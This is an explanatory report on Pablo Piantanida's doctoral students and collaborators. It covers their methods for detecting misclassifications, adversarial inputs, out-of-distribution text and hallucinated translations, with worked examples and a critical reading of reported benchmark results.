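# Pablo Piantanida's doctoral students and their influence on reliable machine learning

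## Piantanida, his doctoral students and the problem they worked on

A trained machine-learning model returns an answer for every input, even when that answer is wrong. Pablo Piantanida, an information theorist who directs the International Laboratory on Learning Systems (ILLS) in Montreal, has worked on this problem with doctoral students and collaborators since about 2020. Most of their methods leave the model unchanged and add a separate calculation that flags answers a user should not trust.

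Much of the work concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier's last step gives each class a softmax probability, and the class with the largest becomes the answer. Because these probabilities sum to one, the calculation leaves no room for "none of these". In *Information-Theoretic Methods in Data Sciences*, Piantanida (2022) reviewed evidence that the largest probability often does not drop on difficult inputs. As researchers corrupt test images more heavily, accuracy falls and the networks' uncertainty estimates get worse, so some mistakes come with high confidence. One of his examples is software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The clinic uses the model's answer if its confidence clears a threshold, and otherwise a person looks at the image, so the arrangement works well only if the confidence is reliable.

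### Four kinds of failure

A classifier's simplest failure is a wrong prediction. For example, a photo app might file a picture of a husky under wolves, even though the picture is much like those in its training data. Misclassification detection means deciding whether a classifier's prediction on a given input is likely to be wrong.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data. For example, someone might point a plant-identification app at a shoe, and the app would name a plant. In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) describe the inputs a model receives after release as a mixture of inputs from the training distribution and inputs from elsewhere. They assume nothing about the proportions of the mixture or about what the OOD inputs look like, because they think it is unrealistic to model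 how a body of text will change. A model can still give the right answer on an OOD input. For instance, a classifier trained on film reviews may judge a restaurant review correctly.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For instance, a few small stickers on a stop sign can cause a car's camera system to mistake it for a speed limit sign. Adversarial examples differ from other kinds of model error because they involve an opponent, who can try several kinds of alteration and keep the one that works.

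Hallucination occurs when a model generates fluent text that its source or the facts do not support. A translation model, for example, might turn a sentence about a delayed train into a well-formed sentence about a hotel breakfast. A reader who does not know the original language may have no way to notice the error.

### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector computes a score for one input or output and rejects it when the score crosses a threshold. The direction is a matter of convention. Colombo and colleagues score similarity to the training data and reject low values, whereas Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, score anomaly and reject high ones. Darrin and colleagues need no OOD examples to set their threshold. They use the training data alone and fix the share of familiar examples that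 the detector may wrongly flag.

Suppose that a classifier makes ten predictions, six right and four wrong, and that a detector gives them these scores, with high scores meaning suspicion:

| Score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | right |

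With the threshold at 0.50, the detector rejects three of the four wrong predictions and one right one. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also reject more right predictions. Researchers therefore usually use a measure that does not depend on a single threshold, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of good cases wrongly rejected as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one.

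The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. The wrong predictions at 0.90 and 0.80 each outscore all six right ones, the one at 0.60 outscores five, and the one at 0.35 outscores four. The wrong prediction therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 87.5%. Random scores would give about 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

The error rate at 95% detection is the share of right predictions a detector rejects when it catches at least 95% of the wrong ones. Here the detector has to catch all four wrong predictions, since three would be only 75%, so it must reject every score of 0.35 or more. That also rejects the right predictions at 0.70 and 0.40, which are two of six, or 33%. *Decoding Misclassification Errors through Model Prediction Diversity* (Piantanida, 2024) uses this version. Other papers fix the share of right predictions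 accepted at 95% and measure the share of wrong predictions that are also accepted. On the same ten scores, the detector must then accept all six right predictions, so it rejects only scores above 0.70 and accepts two of the four wrong predictions, an error rate of 50%. The 33% and the 50% describe the same detector, so results from papers that use different versions can't be compared directly.

A single bad miss also affects the two measures differently. If the wrong prediction at 0.35 had scored 0.08 instead, the AUROC would fall from 87.5% to 75%. The error rate at 95% detection would rise from 33% to 83%, because the detector would have to reject five of the six correct predictions to catch that wrong one.

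The obvious ideal score for detecting misclassification is the true probability that the prediction is wrong given the input, but nobody has access to it. In the 2024 talk, Piantanida presented a theorem on why more data does not solve the problem in general. The theorem concerns procedures for two-class tasks that put a confidence interval around the probability of a label at a new input, where the interval must be valid whatever distribution the data came from. If no single input has a positive chance of recurring and the labels are uncertain even given the input, the expected length of the interval stays above a fixed bound however large the training set grows. Roughly, an input that appears only once comes with one label, which reveals little about how often the label would have been different. Detectors can still work well on real data, but the theorem rules out a tight guarantee without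 assumptions, so the case for any particular score has to rest partly on experiments.

### Piantanida's route from information theory

Piantanida received his first degrees from the University of Buenos Aires in 2003 and his doctorate from Université Paris-Sud in 2007. In October 2007 he joined Supélec, the French engineering school that later became part of CentraleSupélec. He was an associate professor of network information theory there and coordinated the information theory group of its signals and systems laboratory, according to CentraleSupélec's *Juan-Pablo Piantanida*. He worked on subjects in communication engineering, namely compressing data held in several places, coding, generating secret keys and security. In 2015 he was still lecturing on channels with an eavesdropper. From 2016 his talks turned to the connections between information theory, statistics and machine learning,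 and he spent 2018 to 2019 as a visiting researcher at Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute.

In the 2022 talk, Piantanida described his research as bringing mathematical tools from information theory to machine learning. Claude Shannon's entropy, the central quantity of information theory, measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution, so it can be applied to a classifier's output, which is a probability distribution. Piantanida asked how to measure uncertainty from a model's predictions and how to detect uncertainty caused by drifting data. He presented work on misclassification, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial robustness under the heading of AI safety. His stated aim is "building safe and trustworthy AI systems", and in that talk safety largely means knowing when to rely on a prediction.

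Piantanida now directs ILLS, which brings together McGill University, the École de technologie supérieure (ÉTS) and Mila in Canada, and Université Paris-Saclay, CentraleSupélec and the national research centre CNRS in France, according to Mila's *Portrait of Pablo Piantanida*. Mila has had two entries for him, which give his status differently. In November 2026, *Portrait de Pablo Piantanida* listed him as an associate academic member, which agrees with his own page. The other entry, *Pablo Piantanida*, had no biography and labelled him "Alumni" in October 2025. It looks like a leftover duplicate, and the first entry is the better guide because it is fuller and more recent. By November 2026 his programme had also widened to include systems of several cooperating agents and the auditing of AI systems on a limited testing budget.

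### The doctoral researchers

Four doctoral researchers took part in much of the work: Federica Granese, Marine Picot, Eduardo Dadalto and Maxime Darrin. This report calls them "Piantanida's students" for convenience. All four published with him, but the only record found that names official supervisors is Granese's, and it does not list him.

Granese was a doctoral candidate at Inria-Saclay, a centre of the French national institute for computer science, from October 2019 to April 2023, and received a joint degree from École Polytechnique and Sapienza University of Rome. Her thesis is titled *Towards Securing Machine Learning Algorithms through Misclassification Detection and Adversarial Attack Detection* (2023) in the French record and *Towards Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* in Sapienza's, which lists Daniele Gorla and Catuscia Palamidessi as the supervisors. She had already written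 with both of them, without Piantanida, about privacy in social networks.

Piantanida is documented as a co-author of Granese's doctoral work, but it is unconfirmed whether École Polytechnique also gave him a formal supervisory role. He, Gorla and Palamidessi were co-authors on DOCTOR, her 2021 misclassification detector, and he later wrote with her about attack detection and privacy. Granese spent the last six months of her doctorate as an intern at ÉTS in Montreal, where ILLS is based, studying how to detect errors when a model outlines tumours in MRI scans. She then became a postdoctoral fellow at Sorbonne Université and the French development research institute IRD, working on the reliability of models that read electrocardiograms, and still held that post in 2024.

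Marine Picot defended *Protecting Deep Learning Systems Against Attacks: Enhancing Adversarial Robustness and Detection* on 7 March 2023, according to McGill University's *PhD defence of Marine Picot* (2023). Half of the thesis is about training a model to keep predicting the right class under attack. For this she used the Fisher-Rao distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are along the curved space that such distributions form. She also extended the method to software that estimates the state of an electricity grid. The other half is about adding detectors to the model, built on data depth, a statistical measure of how central a point is within a cloud of data. The bibliography *Marine Picot* lists her publications up to a 2024 paper about hallucinated translations. No record was found of her official supervisors or of her employment after the doctorate.

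Dadalto trained as an aerospace engineer in Brazil and as an applied mathematician in Toulouse. He did his doctorate in machine learning from November 2020 to March 2024 at CentraleSupélec's signals and systems laboratory, together with IBM Research, on a grant from the French public investment bank. From October 2022 to January 2023 he was an intern at Mila and ILLS. He worked at Future Frame, in San Francisco and Paris, from April to November 2024. No thesis record was found for him, so the title and official supervisors are missing here.

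Eduardo Dadalto Câmara Gomes appears in the literature as both "Eduardo D. C. Gomes" and "Eduardo Dadalto", so anyone counting his papers under one form will miss some of them. The 2022 paper by Colombo and colleagues gives Gomes an e-mail address in the name of Eduardo Dadalto, and Dadalto lists the same paper among his own. Darrin and colleagues print the name in full.

The status of Darrin's doctorate is the least certain. In September 2023 Darrin (2023) described it as a joint degree between ILLS/CentraleSupélec and Mila/McGill, on information theory for the robustness and risk assessment of language models. He had first come to CentraleSupélec as an intern in 2020, to work on certifying machine-learning algorithms. In June 2026 Mila's *Portrait de Maxime Darrin* still listed him as a doctoral student at McGill, and no thesis title or defence record was found. He has a principal supervisor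 and a co-supervisor, whose names are unconfirmed. Piantanida would be the co-supervisor if Darrin's case matches those of the current McGill doctoral students on Piantanida's Mila entry, who have other principal supervisors. Alongside the doctorate Darrin has taught at aivancity, a private school in Paris, and the school's *Maxime DARRIN* gives his title as affiliate professor of AI ethics.

### The collaborators

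Unlike these four, Pierre Colombo came to this work with a doctorate, which he completed at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris in 2021. His thesis, *Learning to represent and generate text using information measures*, gave him a background in both language and information theory. By 2022 he had a post at CentraleSupélec, in its mathematics and computer science laboratory rather than the signals laboratory where Piantanida and Dadalto worked. His 2024 paper with Darrin also lists an affiliation with a Paris company, "Equal"; no record was found of his title there. His joint work with the group covers OOD detection for text classifiers and text generators, and the detection of adversarial attacks.

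Marco Romanelli co-wrote DOCTOR and several of the later papers on wrong predictions and on attacks, first with Granese and then with Dadalto. Guillaume Staerman, who was at Inria in 2022, co-wrote the papers on text detectors with Colombo, Dadalto and Darrin. Romanelli and Staerman both worked with Picot, Granese, Colombo and Piantanida on *A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2023), which has Picot and Granese as joint first authors.

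## Detecting wrong predictions and attacks, 2021 to 2024

DOCTOR is a post-hoc method for detecting misclassifications. It scores the predictions of a trained classifier without changing the classifier. Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) presented it at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and reported that it beat the best existing methods on images and text. The method's reasoning is sound, and the calculation takes one line of code. The reported lead is partly real and partly due to how they computed their results.

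### From the ideal detector to DOCTOR

The derivation starts from the ideal score, the true probability Pe(x) that the classifier's answer to an input x is wrong. If photos exactly like x show a husky 70% of the time and the classifier answers "husky", then Pe(x) is 0.3. The ideal detector compares how common x is among wrongly classified inputs with how common it is among correctly classified ones. By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to setting a threshold on the odds of error, Pe(x) / (1 − Pe(x)). No other detector can catch the same share of errors while rejecting fewer correct predictions.

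Since Pe(x) is unknown, DOCTOR substitutes 1 − s, where s is the sum of the squared softmax probabilities. This is the chance that two labels, picked independently at random according to the model's probabilities, will differ. It is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and it grows as the probability spreads out. DOCTOR rejects the prediction when (1 − s) / s exceeds a threshold.

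The paper calls this version D-alpha. A second version, D-beta, puts one minus the largest softmax probability in place of Pe(x), so its ratio is (1 − m) / m, where m is the largest probability. The usual baseline, maximum softmax, simply rejects a prediction when m is low. Two predictions over three classes show how the scores differ:

| Softmax probabilities | Largest probability | Sum of squares | D-alpha ratio | D-beta ratio |
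|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 1, D-alpha accepts the prediction that splits its probability between two classes and rejects the one that spreads it over three. Maximum softmax and D-beta must accept both or reject both.

D-alpha is not obviously right to separate the two predictions. If the softmax probabilities were exactly correct, both would be wrong 40% of the time, and maximum softmax, which treats them alike, would be the best possible detector. The squares can help only when the model's probabilities are inaccurate and the smaller ones give some information about the error.

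Granese and colleagues prove that the true error probability, Pe(x), lies between 1 − √s and 1 − s, plus or minus a margin that grows with the gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The gap is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For the prediction (0.6, 0.4, 0), the range is 0.28 to 0.48 if the model's probabilities are perfect. A divergence of only 0.01 widens it by 0.28 at each end, to roughly 0 to 0.76. The theorem therefore gives a reason to try the score, but little indication of how well it will work on a real classifier.

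### What the image experiments showed

The authors tested DOCTOR on four image datasets and three sets of reviews, using classifiers that others had trained. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier got 95% of the test images right. Using only the classifier's outputs, D-alpha reached an AUROC of 94.0% there, against 93.8% for maximum softmax. The two methods differed by at most 0.1 points on the other three image datasets.

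DOCTOR does better when it also has access to the network's internals. It can then shift every pixel slightly, in the direction that raises the suspicion score, before scoring an image. This helps if the score rises more for wrong predictions than for right ones. The main competing method in this setting was ODIN, which Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant had designed for OOD inputs. ODIN uses the largest softmax probability, but it also shifts the pixels and divides the network's raw outputs by a number called the "temperature" to flatten or sharpen the probabilities.

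The table gives the percentage of right predictions that each detector rejected when it caught 95% of the wrong ones, so lower is better.

| Dataset | D-alpha, outputs only | Maximum softmax | D-alpha with nudge | D-beta with nudge | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 13.9 | 13.4 | 18.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.6 | 40.5 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 45.8 | 45.8 | 43.3 | 45.1 | 45.3 |
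| SVHN (house numbers) | 38.6 | 38.6 | 36.6 | 38.4 | 40.7 |

D-alpha beat ODIN by 2 to 5 points, but ODIN ran without its nudge. The researchers tried 24 sizes for the nudge and chose zero because they wanted settings that worked well on average across the datasets. ODIN's nudge changes the image to raise the largest probability, while D-beta's lowers it. On CIFAR-10, D-beta did slightly better than D-alpha even though it uses only the largest probability, so the gain there comes from the direction of the nudge rather than the squares. On the other three datasets, D-alpha rejected 1 to 2 points fewer correct predictions than D-beta, so the squares may help, although the two versions also ran at different temperatures.

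The authors chose these settings for both ODIN and DOCTOR using results on the test datasets, without separate validation data, so all the tuned figures are probably a little optimistic.

Granese and colleagues also added OOD images to the test, making up as much as half of the inputs that a detector should reject. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, D-alpha beat ODIN in every mixture. With CIFAR-100, D-alpha did not always beat ODIN. When half of the inputs to reject came from iSUN, a set of scene photographs, D-alpha wrongly rejected 57.8% of correct predictions, compared with 56.8% for ODIN.

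### The puzzle of D-beta

One figure in the main results cannot be right. On CIFAR-10, using only the model's outputs, D-beta has an AUROC of 68.5% and maximum softmax has 93.8%. The two values should be identical, because AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, and both methods order them the same way. D-beta's score, (1 − m) / m, always falls as the maximum softmax probability m rises.

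An appendix describes how the authors computed the AUROC. They took the smallest and largest score, placed evenly spaced thresholds between them and traced the curve from those points. This is risky with a confident classifier, because most of its predictions have a largest probability very close to 1. Their scores crowd together at one end, and a coarse grid of thresholds can step over most of them at once. The appendix shows how much the CIFAR-10 results, again with outputs only, depend on the number of thresholds:

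| Number of thresholds | D-alpha AUROC | D-beta AUROC | Maximum softmax AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69.8 | 50.0 | 75.7 |
| 100 | 85.1 | 61.8 | 88.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.3 | 66.5 | 92.5 |
| 10,000 | 93.7 | 68.5 | 93.9 |

The threshold grid affects the comparison. Even at 10,000 thresholds, maximum softmax is 0.2 points ahead of D-alpha, whereas D-alpha is 0.2 points ahead in the main results, so a difference of that size doesn't show which method is better here.

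The number of thresholds does not, however, explain why D-beta levels off far below the others. Its 68.5% area under the curve must be wrong, because at 10,000 thresholds D-beta rejects 18.6% of right predictions when it catches 95% of errors. The curve must stay at 95% or higher across the remaining 81.4% of its width, so the area under it is at least 0.95 × 0.814, or 77.3%. The curve may have stopped before the point where the detector rejects everything, which would leave out part of the area. The paper does not report whether this happened.

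The same problem undermines the paper's most impressive gains, which are on text. On Amazon fashion reviews, when set to catch 95% of errors, D-alpha also rejected 27.1% of correct predictions, D-beta 26.3% and maximum softmax 50.1%. Since D-beta ranks reviews exactly as maximum softmax does, the 24-point gap between them must come from the evaluation, and D-alpha's similar gap probably does too. Threshold spacing can produce effects like this. On CIFAR-10, using 10,000 thresholds instead of 1,000 lowered the figure for maximum softmax from 28.9% to 18.0%.

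The results on IMDb film reviews are inconsistent even without considering D-beta. The reviews have only two classes, positive and negative, so the probabilities are m and 1 − m, and the sum of squares rises and falls with m. All three scores must therefore rank the reviews identically, yet the paper reports 54.2% for D-alpha and 61.7% for maximum softmax. In an artificial two-class experiment, it also reports an AUROC of 78% for D-alpha and 70% for maximum softmax. The paper attributes this gap to useful information that maximum softmax discards, but with two classes m determines both probabilities, so no information is lost.

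The results with nudged images are therefore the best evidence for DOCTOR. When only a classifier's outputs are available, D-alpha should perform about as well as maximum softmax. In the Python package detectors, the method named DOCTOR is D-alpha.

### Learning which confusions matter

D-alpha treats all classes alike, so a prediction split between cat and dog gets the same score as one split between cat and truck, although classifiers confuse cats with dogs far more often. In *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023), Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues replaced this equal treatment with weights learned from a classifier's past mistakes. They call the new score relative uncertainty, or Rel-U.

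For every ordered pair of different classes (cat-dog and dog-cat count separately), Rel-U multiplies the two softmax probabilities and a weight for that pair, then adds up the results. If every weight is 1, the total is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, because the products of all pairs, including each class with itself, add up to 1. D-alpha uses this same quantity, so DOCTOR is the special case of Rel-U in which all confusions count equally.

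Suppose the three classes in the earlier example are cat, dog and truck, and that the cat-dog pair has weight 1 while both pairs involving truck have weight 0.2. The prediction (0.6, 0.4, 0) then scores 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the prediction (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) scores 2 × (0.12 + 0.024 + 0.008) = 0.30. With equal weights, the scores are 0.48 and 0.56. The learned weights can therefore reverse the order, making the cat-or-dog prediction the more suspicious one.

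Dadalto and colleagues compute the weights from a set of predictions known to be right or wrong. A pair of classes gets a large weight if the two tend to share probability in wrong predictions but not in right ones. If the difference is negative, the weight is zero. A formula gives the weights directly, so there is no further neural network to train. Unlike DOCTOR, Rel-U needs labelled examples, but a few hundred to a few thousand are enough.

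The main experiment covered 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method. Its error rate is the share of wrong predictions a detector accepted when it accepted 95% of right ones, which differs from the measure in the DOCTOR paper. Rel-U had the lowest error rate in 11 combinations. For a DenseNet network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, it accepted 18.3% of wrong predictions, compared with 21.5% for DOCTOR, 24.5% for ODIN and 32.7% for maximum softmax. A small neural network trained to spot errors from the same labelled examples accepted 37.3%, so extra data alone does not account for Rel-U's result.

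Rel-U did clearly worse than DOCTOR when the same DenseNet was trained with Mixup, a method that blends pairs of images. Rel-U missed 37.6% of errors, while DOCTOR missed 24.5%. ODIN did best in all four comparisons on networks trained with logit normalisation. AUROC barely differed between the methods, so Rel-U's advantage is mostly at thresholds where the detector accepts nearly all correct predictions.

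The results also depend on tuning. The authors tuned the temperature and the nudge for both DOCTOR and Rel-U, plus one further setting that only Rel-U has. In a separate comparison without this tuning, Rel-U was slightly worse than DOCTOR on all four CIFAR models. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, untuned Rel-U let through 51.7% of errors and untuned DOCTOR 76.0%. That network's probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning its confidence did not match how often it was right. After the authors corrected this with a single temperature, DOCTOR's rate dropped to 55.4% and Rel-U's was 53.0%. Rel-U is useful when the classifier has not been calibrated, but calibration removes most of its advantage over DOCTOR.

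### Training a classifier to resist attacks

DOCTOR and Rel-U deal with mistakes that a classifier makes without being attacked. One way to counter deliberate attacks is to make the classifier harder to fool. *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization* (Picot, Messina and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method for this. For each training image, the method finds a slightly altered copy that changes the model's probabilities as much as possible. It then adjusts the model to classify the original correctly, with a penalty on the Fisher-Rao distance between the probabilities for the original and the copy.

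A setting controls the strength of the penalty. Small alterations can still change the model's answer if the penalty is too weak, but a penalty that is too strong makes the model give almost the same probabilities for every image.

An established method, TRADES, works the same way but uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For small changes in the probabilities, that divergence is approximately half the square of the Fisher-Rao distance, so the two penalties differ in shape only when an alteration changes the prediction a lot. The difference in experiments was also modest. The model trained with the Fisher-Rao penalty classified 51.45% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 50.47% for the TRADES model. Both were about 86% accurate on clean images. Training with the Fisher-Rao penalty took 11 hours, compared with nearly 14 for TRADES.

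That comparison kept the other training settings the same for both methods. In a wider comparison in the same paper, TRADES was more accurate than the Fisher-Rao model under attack, at 52.12%, but less accurate on clean images, at 84.79% against 85.98%. The Fisher-Rao penalty thus gave a slightly better balance between clean and attacked images in less time. The Fisher-Rao model still got almost half of the attacked images wrong.

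### Detecting attacks

The other option is to add a detector that flags altered inputs. Researchers had usually tested such detectors against one attack at a time, which favours a detector designed for that attack. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022) proposed a stricter test. They apply a collection of attacks to each image and discard the altered copies that fail to fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on an image only if it flags every remaining copy.

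They applied the test to five existing detectors, and performance mostly fell. One of them, feature squeezing, simplifies an image and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. For one family of attacks on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was about 93% against the standard kind of attack and 75% against the whole collection. Most of the drop came from one new kind of attack, which pushes images towards the region where the classifier is least certain, whereas the standard attack aims for a wrong answer. Feature squeezing scored only 73.5% against the new attack on its own. Averaged over the main families of attack, the best of the five detectors reached 71.8% on CIFAR-10 and the worst 53.0%, close to chance.

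A MEAD score depends on which attacks are in the collection, because each added attack is another one the detector could miss. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the collections match. MEAD also assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the detector, so even a good score would not show that a detector can withstand someone who has studied it. Granese and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave attackers who know the detector to future work.

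In 2023 Picot and colleagues introduced HAMPER, a detector based on a kind of data depth called halfspace-mass depth. It treats the training data as a cloud of points, cuts the cloud in two at random many times, and averages the share of points that lie on the same side as the new input. An outlier usually has fewer points on its side than a central input does, so a low average is a warning sign. HAMPER's AUROC was higher than the best competing detector's by 13.1% on SVHN, 14.6% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on CIFAR-100.

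*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) applies halfspace-mass depth to text in a detector called LAROUSSE, and introduces STAKEOUT, a benchmark for comparing detectors of attacks on text. Earlier detectors often used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data relative to the spread in each direction. Computing it requires estimating how every pair of dimensions varies together and inverting the resulting matrix. Language models represent a text with hundreds of numbers or more, which makes the estimate unreliable and the inversion computationally intensive. Halfspace-mass depth avoids both steps because it only measures how much of the data falls on each side of a cut.

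## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and hallucinated translations, 2022 to 2024

The Fisher-Rao distance, which Picot and colleagues used in 2021 to train classifiers to resist attacks, can also help detect out-of-distribution inputs. Dadalto, publishing as Gomes, used it to build a detector called Igeood. The group then moved from images to text classifiers, and then to models that generate text. For these models, an unfamiliar input turned out not to be a reliable predictor of a bad output.

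### Igeood: distance from the familiar classes

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, compare two softmax outputs by multiplying their probabilities class by class, taking the square root of each product and adding up the results. The distance is twice the arccosine of that sum:

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(√(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …)

For the outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the products of the matching probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05, their square roots are 0.671 and 0.224, and the sum of the roots is about 0.894. The arccosine of 0.894 is 0.464, and the distance is twice that, about 0.93. Identical outputs are at distance 0, and outputs with no class in common are at the maximum distance, π, or about 3.14. The same change in probability produces a larger distance near certainty. In a two-class output, raising a probability from 0.90 to 0.99 covers a distance of 0.44, while raising it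 from 0.51 to 0.60 covers 0.18.

Igeood computes a centroid for each class, which is the output with the smallest average distance to the model's outputs on training images of that class. A new image's score is the sum of its output's distances to all the centroids. A low sum marks the image as OOD, because an uncertain output tends to have a smaller sum than a confident one. Suppose there are three classes, and each centroid gives its own class a probability of 1. A fully confident output is at distance 0 from one centroid and π from each of the other two, for a sum of 6.28. An output of one third for every class is 1.91 from each centroid, for a sum of 5.73. The sum worked slightly better than the distance to the nearest centroid.

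The new distance made little difference when it used only the classifier's outputs. Averaged over two networks, three familiar datasets and eight OOD datasets, Igeood rejected 51.6% of OOD images when it kept 95% of familiar ones. ODIN without its pixel nudge rejected 50.3%, and maximum softmax rejected 44.9%. The larger gains came from using the hidden layers, which turn an image into long lists of numbers before the network computes the softmax probabilities.

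The leading method there was a 2018 detector by Kimin Lee and colleagues. At each hidden layer, it measures the Mahalanobis distance from the new image to the average of each class and keeps the smallest. Igeood instead represents the image and each class at each layer with a bell curve for every coordinate, and takes the Fisher-Rao distance from the image to the nearest class. If the image's curves have the same widths as the class's, this distance, like the Mahalanobis distance, depends on how many standard deviations separate them, but extreme coordinates count for less. A coordinate 20 standard deviations away is only about four times as distant as one 2 away.

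Both detectors combine their layer scores using weights learned from examples of familiar and unfamiliar images, so their performance depends heavily on where the unfamiliar examples come from. When the detectors learned from real OOD images, Gomes and colleagues reported that Igeood had an average gain of 11.2 points over the Mahalanobis detector in the share of OOD images rejected, again with 95% of familiar images kept. However, the averages they print, 81.1% for the Mahalanobis detector and 92.9% for Igeood, differ by 11.8 points. When the detectors learned from adversarial examples instead, the gain was 2.5 points, from 77.0% to 79.5%.

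Tuning on OOD data makes a detector look better than it would in use, because nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs a model will meet after release. In this experiment, the 1,000 OOD images for tuning came from the same dataset as the OOD images in the test. Igeood estimated the average and spread of the tuning images' features and included a distance to those estimates, whereas the Mahalanobis detector used the images only to choose its settings and weights. Some of the 11 points may therefore come from this extra information rather than from the Fisher-Rao distance.

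The comparison with adversarial examples is fairer. Igeood won in three of the six combinations of network and dataset and lost in the other three. Its average lead comes mostly from CIFAR-100, where it gained 10.5 points on one network and 7.7 on the other.

Different detectors fail on different kinds of unfamiliar image, so in *Combine and Conquer*, Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024) merged 14 detectors. They turned each detector's score into a p-value, the share of familiar inputs that score as low or lower, and pooled the p-values with methods from meta-analysis.

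### Using every layer of a text classifier

Detectors for text usually used only the last hidden layer. Colombo and colleagues thought this wasted information, and in 2022 they built TRUSTED, a detector that uses all the layers. It works on classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, three widely used language models. Every layer of such a model represents a text as a list of numbers of the same length, so TRUSTED can average the lists. It then measures how central this average is among the averages of training texts that the classifier gave the same label.

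TRUSTED uses a data depth like the one in LAROUSSE, except that every random cut goes through the new text. For each cut, it takes the share of training texts on the side with fewer of them, then averages these shares. A cut with 30% of the training texts on one side and 70% on the other scores 0.30, and a cut with all of them on one side scores 0.

Colombo and colleagues trained classifiers on four datasets of reviews, newsgroup posts and questions, and tested them on eight sources of OOD text. They repeated the training with three random seeds and saved each classifier at several points, because a detector can perform well on one version of a model and be mediocre on the next. Across all the methods compared, the study covers more than 51,000 configurations. TRUSTED reached an average AUROC of 97.0%, against 93.8% for the Mahalanobis distance on the last layer and 89.7% for maximum softmax.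 When set to catch 95% of OOD texts, TRUSTED wrongly rejected 15.4% of familiar texts, while the Mahalanobis detector wrongly rejected 19.8%.

This result required both depth and averaging across layers. On the last layer alone, depth reached an AUROC of 92.6%, slightly worse than the Mahalanobis distance. Averaging the layers cut the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC to 81.2%, perhaps because that distance suits data in a single bell-shaped cloud. Depth does not assume that shape, and it improved when it used all the layers. The Mahalanobis detector still did better on classifiers trained on TREC, a set of questions, by 99.0% to 97.6%.

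Averaging the layers can hide a text that looks odd at only one of them. In their 2024 paper, Darrin and colleagues instead computed a standard anomaly score at every layer and tested whether a text's full list of scores was unusual compared with the lists for training texts. This method doesn't require anyone to choose a layer. Where the anomaly score depends on the class, they repeated the test for each class and kept the lowest result, because a familiar text should fit at least one class well.

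They tested it on a new benchmark, MILTOOD-C, with 27 datasets in English, French, German and Spanish and classifiers with between 2 and 150 classes. The best combination scores each layer by the text's cosine similarity (how closely two lists of numbers point the same way) to its closest match in the training data, then applies the depth from TRUSTED to the list of scores. It reached an AUROC of 99%, compared with 92% for cosine similarity on the last layer, and cut the false alarm rate from 22% to 2%. It also did better than the best single layer for each task, chosen with hindsight.

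The 99% is probably too high to expect on a new task, because it is the best result from 15 combinations of layer score and anomaly detector on the same benchmark. The same depth gave only 81% when the layer scores were Mahalanobis distances. Isolation forest, which flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest, was a safer choice. It improved on the last layer with all three kinds of layer score and reached 94% with two of them.

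TRUSTED, which combines averaged layers with depth, did much worse on this benchmark, scoring 74% compared with 97.0% in 2022. The new benchmark has more classes, more languages and different pairs of datasets, so it is hard to tell which change caused the drop.

### RainProof: unfamiliar text and the quality of the output

A text generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary rather than to a short list of classes. *RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from these probabilities alone, so it needs no access to the hidden layers.

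One version of RainProof measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely, and averages the result over the sentence. It uses the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with a parameter alpha that controls how much the many improbable tokens count. The divergence is zero for a uniform distribution and grows as probability concentrates on fewer tokens, so a higher score means less uncertainty. The paper's formula rejects inputs with a high score, but its text describes the score as the model's uncertainty, which is the opposite. Anyone rebuilding the detector should check the direction in the released code.

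The other version uses examples of normal output instead of the uniform distribution. It averages the next-token distributions over the whole sentence and finds the closest average in a reference set of familiar inputs. If the closest one is far away, it rejects the input. Using more than about 1,200 reference examples made little difference.

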